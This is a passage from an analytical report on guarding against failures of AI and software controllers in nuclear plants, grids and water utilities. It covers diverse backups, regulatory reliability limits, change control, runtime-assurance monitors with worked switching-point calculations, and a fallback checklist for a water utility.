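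1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough diversity and enough layers of defence, in a level of detail that matches the digital system's importance to risk.
2. The applicant analyses each supposed shared failure with realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The applicant shows that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant to risk. If it is significant and no other measure is shown to be adequate, the plant must have a diverse means.
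4. The control room has displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

The commissioners' marked-up copy, NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, shows they tightened the third point. The staff had written that the assessment "may" demonstrate these things, and the commissioners changed "may" to "must".

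The revision makes sense if a plant would otherwise spend millions on a backup for a trivial failure. But an applicant can now avoid adding a backup by showing, probably with a PRA, that the failure is not significant to risk. If the PRA leaves out faulty updates, it will understate the risk of a shared software failure and make the backup look unnecessary. The fourth point reduces this problem, since operators would normally still have separate displays and controls.

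The policy relies on the list of events in the safety analysis, much as a fault tree relies on a list of causes. Under the realistic method, applicants combine the software failure with those events. The event that occurred at Forsmark was missing from the plant's safety analysis.

NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) announced the guidance that NRC staff use to apply the policy in their reviews. The guidance covers shared failures from "latent design defects", meaning unnoticed faults already in the design. A faulty update counts if the plant reviews the updated design, but a pumping program that a town has outgrown does not. NRC staff do not intend to use the guidance to impose new requirements on plants that already have approval.

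Reactor licensing rules may soon rely more on risk estimates. In 2026 the NRC proposed more flexible and risk-informed methods as part of what it calls its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades.

### What a second system costs

The US nuclear industry objects mainly that diverse backups can be a poor use of money. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), these backups make plants more complex, raise operating costs, divert resources from more important safety work, and still miss some shared causes. The institute wants engineers to use diversity where an analysis supports it. Under its method, engineers list unsafe commands using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treat any that could occur in several redundant channels and damage the core as a common-cause failure, and match the strength of the protection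 to the risk.

The institute cites a tenfold fall in the average core damage frequency of US plants between 1992 and 2020 as evidence for focusing on risk. No US power reactor had a core-damage accident in those years, so the figure must come from probabilistic risk assessments. Plants reduced the risks in their models, though some of the fall may come from changes to the models themselves. The figure doesn't measure how risks outside the models changed.

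A second system can also act when it shouldn't. A 2020 draft of the NRC guidance warns that a shared digital fault can itself start a safety function without need. Adding a backup creates another possible source of false actions. Suppose each of two protection systems fails to act on 1 demand in 100 and acts falsely once in twenty years, and that their failures are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act when needed | False actions per year |
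|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two systems, either can act | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Two systems, both must agree | 0.02 | Close to 0 |

If either system can act, the backup prevents 0.0099 failures per demand and adds 0.05 false actions a year. With one demand every ten years, the backup is worth having on safety grounds if a missed action does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false one. That is easily true for shutting down a reactor in an emergency, but may not be for disconnecting a power station from a strained grid. A fault shared by both systems would make the backup less useful and raise the ratio needed to justify it.

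The NRC's policy allows cheaper backups. Operators can start the backup by hand if they have enough time, and it doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment if it is good enough for the job. A manual backup won't start automatically when it isn't needed, but it relies on people noticing the failure.

### Limits on what an owner may claim

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) restricts the reliability that an owner can claim for software. ONR and other European nuclear regulators advise "extreme caution" about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. ONR also says in its safety principles that claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than 1 in 100,000.

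The Sizewell B nuclear plant has a target of at most one failure in ten million demands. If its software can be credited with no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, the owner needs a second system that fails at most once in every 1,000 cases where the first has failed. That figure is easier to justify for a system that works on a different principle than for another program. The designers of the proposed British EPR reactor added a backup protection system without computers after regulators questioned how much the design relied on software.

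Other process industries set a much lower limit on the risk reduction engineers may claim for ordinary controls. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, an engineer may count an ordinary control system as reducing a risk by a factor of 10 at most, which means assuming that it fails at least 1 time in 10. The engineer must also show that the system is independent of whatever caused the problem. Kenexis warns that a "hot standby", a second computer ready to take over, doesn't count as redundancy. The British flight-planning failure shows why.

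A limit is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it is only a convention. It applies in much the same way to a simple program with years of testing and a complicated new one, so a careful supplier gets little credit for doing better. Analysts can also start treating the limit as an estimate, as Bäckström and colleagues found when they traced the customary figure of 1 in 10,000. A learned controller could be far worse than the limit, so owners still need evidence that theirs meets it, and new evidence after each update.

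### Freezing the controller and reviewing changes

Under the NRC's Section 50.59 rule, the owner of a nuclear plant must assess a change before making it. The owner can make the change without the regulator's approval only if it passes a set of tests. For example, it must not increase the likelihood of a safety equipment malfunction more than minimally, or allow a malfunction with a different result from those in the safety analysis. Every deliberate change therefore has a date and a person responsible for it. But review takes time, and a delay can leave a known fault in service, as happened at the Hornsea wind farm before a planned correction.

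Machine learning complicates approval because a controller could change itself afterward. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Engineers can test a fixed version before anyone uses it and treat the next version as a design change. A system that is still learning would need checks for as long as it operates.

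The European aviation regulator, EASA, also started with fixed models. Its 2021 guidance covered only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

The consultancy Adelard reached a similar conclusion in its report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). According to the report, the owner of a continuously learning system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and mostly assumes that training ends before the system enters service.

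Freezing a controller prevents the kind of change in which the pumping controller gradually trims the tank reserve. It doesn't stop the town from growing. Suppose the controller can cope with peak demand 15 per cent above the highest in its training data, and peak demand grows by 3 per cent a year. The margin runs out after n years, where

1.03ⁿ = 1.15, so n = ln(1.15) / ln(1.03) ≈ 4.7.

In the fifth year the controller will face conditions it can't handle, but no rule about modifications will have required a review, because nobody will have altered it. Adelard acknowledges that continuous learning is particularly useful when conditions change slowly. A frozen controller therefore needs a review date or a condition that triggers one. If the utility reviewed the controller when demand had used up half of the margin, the review would come after about two and a half years, with more than two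 years left to retrain and test the controller.

Change control also fails if the owner never learns of a change. The North American grid standard CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software and settings on important systems and to authorise departures from it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier can update a model and alter how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in the baseline. The utility may then never review the change. This is most likely when the model runs on the supplier's computers. The utility could prevent it with a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before any change.

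### Handing over before a limit

Engineers can also add a monitor that switches control from a complicated controller to a simple, thoroughly checked one when the plant gets too close to a safety limit. They call this runtime assurance, and Valiaveedu's "Guardian Angel" is one version of it. Engineers then don't have to prove that the complicated controller is safe, as long as the monitor, the switch and the simple controller are safe.

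The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His example was the Boeing 777, which has an advanced flight controller and a second one based on the older, better-understood control laws of the 747. US Air Force F-16s have used a related system since 2014 to protect against pilots' mistakes. It predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up if the pilot is about to run out of room. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, which is better evidence than most proposals for learned controllers have. But avoiding the ground is a well-defined task with a known escape manoeuvre, and a water network or grid may have no equivalent manoeuvre.

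The hard part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits until the plant reaches the limit, it is too late, because the plant keeps moving while the simple controller takes over. For the water tank, the monitor should switch when the level falls to

L = L_min + r × t + s + e.

L_min is the lowest acceptable level, r is how fast the tank can empty with the pumps off, and t is the time between the signal to switch and water flowing. The term s is how much further the level can fall once the pumps are running, if demand is higher than they can supply, and e is the largest likely sensor error.

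All the figures here are invented, and levels are in hours of average supply. The tank holds six hours and must never fall below two. At the morning peak the town uses water at 1.5 times the average rate, and starting the pumps takes 20 minutes, so r × t is 0.5. The pumps deliver only 1.2 times the average rate, so over a three-hour peak the level falls by another 0.9. With a sensor error of 0.25, the monitor must switch at

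2 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.25 = 3.65 hours.

The monitor reduces the storage that the learned controller can use to save electricity. The controller could otherwise use the four hours of storage between the limit and the top of the tank, but the monitor restricts it to 2.35 hours, about 40 per cent less. A utility that lowers the switching point to recover those savings gives up part of the monitor's protection.

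The formula also shows which fallbacks are too slow. If a crew needs five hours to reach the pumps, the tank can lose five hours of supply even at average demand. Adding the two-hour minimum puts the switching point at seven hours of supply, which is more than the tank holds. This monitor therefore needs an automatic controller as its fallback, and the crew can only be an additional one.

Drift affects the monitor too. If peak demand rises to 1.8 times the old average and the pumps stay the same, the switching point should be 4.65 hours. A monitor still set to 3.65 hours would let the level fall to one hour, even if both it and the simple controller worked as designed. The monitor therefore needs its own level sensor and a periodic check of the assumptions behind each term in the formula.

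A monitor that protects one plant on a grid can make things worse for the others, as the overvoltage protection on Spanish generators did. Engineers would have to test such monitors together and set them so that one handover doesn't trigger the next.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy" across critical infrastructure. They describe four modes of human oversight and match them to sectors by task complexity, risk level and severity of consequences. This helps an owner decide how much freedom to give a controller, but the monitor still needs a switching point in physical units.

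### Watching and rehearsing

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the two lead authors. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) is voluntary, but it addresses fallbacks more directly than most official documents.

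The agencies warn that adding AI to an existing control network "inevitably generates new failure states" for the whole system. They want operators to cover these in their safety procedures and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Operators should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as a minimum standard of performance or safety for the AI's output. To make this possible, they should keep a list of AI components and everything that depends on them, record inputs and outputs, and define a known good state they can restore the system to.

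The guidance also warns that changing the production process can cause drift. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. CISA and the other agencies say that large language models in particular "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

The guidance gives no numbers for the thresholds, which is understandable because it covers every sector. A bigger problem is that the AI's output looks normal during a silent failure, so a threshold for returning to manual operation should use information the controller doesn't supply, such as a float gauge reading or customers' complaints about pressure.

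Alarms for rare failures are also mostly false, and the agencies advise operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real ones. Suppose the utility runs a daily check for silent drift that catches every real case and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. It would raise about 0.365 false alarms a year and 0.02 real ones, so only about 1 alarm in 19 would be real. Staff could easily learn to dismiss them. Having a quick way to confirm each alarm, such as reading the float gauge, would limit the extra work.

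The agencies recommend continuously updating models with new operating data to improve their accuracy, which is in tension with change control. They also want operators to validate models in simulation before deployment, but frequent updates leave each version with little operating history. An operator has to weigh the drift that an update corrects against the faults it might introduce, and the guidance doesn't explain how.

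The longest worked example in the agencies' guidance is an easy case, because the AI system predicts when a generator will need maintenance but does not control it. If the prediction is wrong, the owner might replace a part too early. A controller that starts and stops pumps can do harm before anyone reads its output. The agencies advise caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, which works for a tank that takes hours to empty but not for a grid that can collapse in 90 seconds.

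Rehearsal is a continuing expense that is easy to cut. The agencies warn that staff may lose the skills for running equipment by hand, but they don't specify how often to practise or for how long. RAND argues that markets are good at cutting costs but often poor at keeping spare capacity for emergencies, so governments should help coordinate and fund a reserve of workers, with paid training places and incentives for experienced staff to stay. A utility that kept such staff on its own would pay the whole cost, even though its neighbours could borrow them in an emergency.

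### Grid and water regulators in 2026

Utility regulators are still finding out where AI is in use. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's regulators began auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers. None of these uses directly controls pumps or power lines, but a bad outage model could still send crews to the wrong place. An audit could give regulators a count of the systems in service, which failure records lack, though it doesn't by itself make a utility safer.

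The US energy regulator, FERC, issued its first compliance guidance on AI in November 2026, but the guidance covers energy trading. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that FERC recommends testing AI trading strategies on past data and auditing them regularly. A company remains responsible for market manipulation even if its AI directed the trades. Testing and auditing would suit grid controllers too, although past data can't show how a controller would respond to a disturbance that hasn't happened before.

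In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to build in resilience now. They compare the spread of AI with how utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and took on security problems they still struggle with. They also point out that AI depends on infrastructure in turn, because it needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

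A grid operator's fallback plan may rely on a remote AI service to help restore power after a blackout, but the same blackout may take that service offline. A water utility could have the same problem if its forecasting model runs in a data centre that depends on the utility's water for cooling. Planners can find these circular dependencies by tracing what the AI service needs to run.

### Combining the four approaches

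Each approach leaves out changes that another can handle. For the water utility, the main gaps are:

| Change | Assume failure | Control changes | Bound the controller | Watch and rehearse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Works if the backup did not receive it | May catch it before installation | Works if the monitor did not receive it | Works if staff notice in time |
| Learning in service | Works if the backup has enough time | Prevented by freezing | Limits the harm | Works if staff track the tank reserve |
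| Growing demand | Works if the backup has spare capacity | Missed without a review date | Works until the monitor's assumptions expire | Works if staff compare demand with the training data |
| Stuck level sensor | Needs a separate sensor | Missed | Needs a separate sensor | Needs a separate gauge |
| Controllers disturbing each other | Backup may join in | Missed if reviewers take one controller at a time | Handovers may spread the disturbance | Needs joint drills with the other zone |

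A separate level gauge improves three of the four approaches, so it is a good first purchase. The last row has no easy remedy, because fixing it requires the owners of different controllers to cooperate.

### A checklist for the water utility

A utility could turn these approaches into four questions and answer them in an afternoon by consulting its engineers, its crew leader and the supplier contract. The answers below are invented but consistent with the earlier example.

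The utility needs to specify which changes in conditions and which changes to the controller trigger a new risk estimate, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing each one.

| Trigger | Who notices | What to recalculate |
|---|---|---|
| New program, model version or retraining | Supplier, who must give notice under the contract | Stoppage rate and repair time; check that the old version still loads |
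| Lower minimum tank level | Engineer who changes the setting | Time available to the crew |
| Peak demand uses up half of the controller's margin | Analyst, from monthly meter readings | Controller's performance and the monitor's switching point |
| Sensor and float gauge differ by more than a quarter of an hour's supply | Operator, at a weekly check | Rate of silent drift |
| Altered pumps, valves or hand switches | Maintenance manager | Whether a crew can still run the plant |
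| Neighbouring zone changes its controller | Neighbouring operator, by agreement | Pressure when both zones start their pumps |

A trigger doesn't always require a full PRA. For a small correction, an engineer might only confirm that the old figures still apply and record the reason. If the supplier updates the controller every month, though, twelve such notes a year can become a formality, so the utility should also redo the full estimate on a fixed date.

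To find what the fallback crew shares with the controller, the engineers list everything the crew needs and mark what the controller also uses. The crew reads the tank level from the controller's sensor, receives the alarm over the controller's network and runs the pumps on the same electricity supply. A float gauge with its own telephone alarm removes the crew's dependence on the sensor and network, and a portable generator gives it a separate electricity supply. Because the crew is one of three that serve ten towns, the utility also has to ask the other nine whether they use the same controller and whose pumps the crews would go to first.

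At present, a silent failure would go unnoticed until customers' taps ran dry. The float gauge can sound an alarm when the tank is half full, with three hours of average supply left. The crew usually arrives in two hours but can take five in bad weather, so the alarm would be early enough on most nights but too late in a storm. Setting it to sound at five hours' supply would cause frequent false alarms, because the tank often falls that low in normal use. It would be better for the gauge to start the pumps through a simple controller and call the crew at the same time. The utility should then test this setup with a stuck-sensor drill.

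In the last test of manual operation, the crew ran the pumps by hand for eight hours on a weekday in spring. The fallback plan assumes manual operation will last a day, but a faulty software update could extend that to a week. The utility could start with a 24-hour test that includes a night shift and a morning peak, then check whether it has enough trained people for the 21 shifts in a week. If it can staff only nine shifts, it can run the pumps by hand for three days, and it has to arrange for help or a working older version of the software before the fourth.
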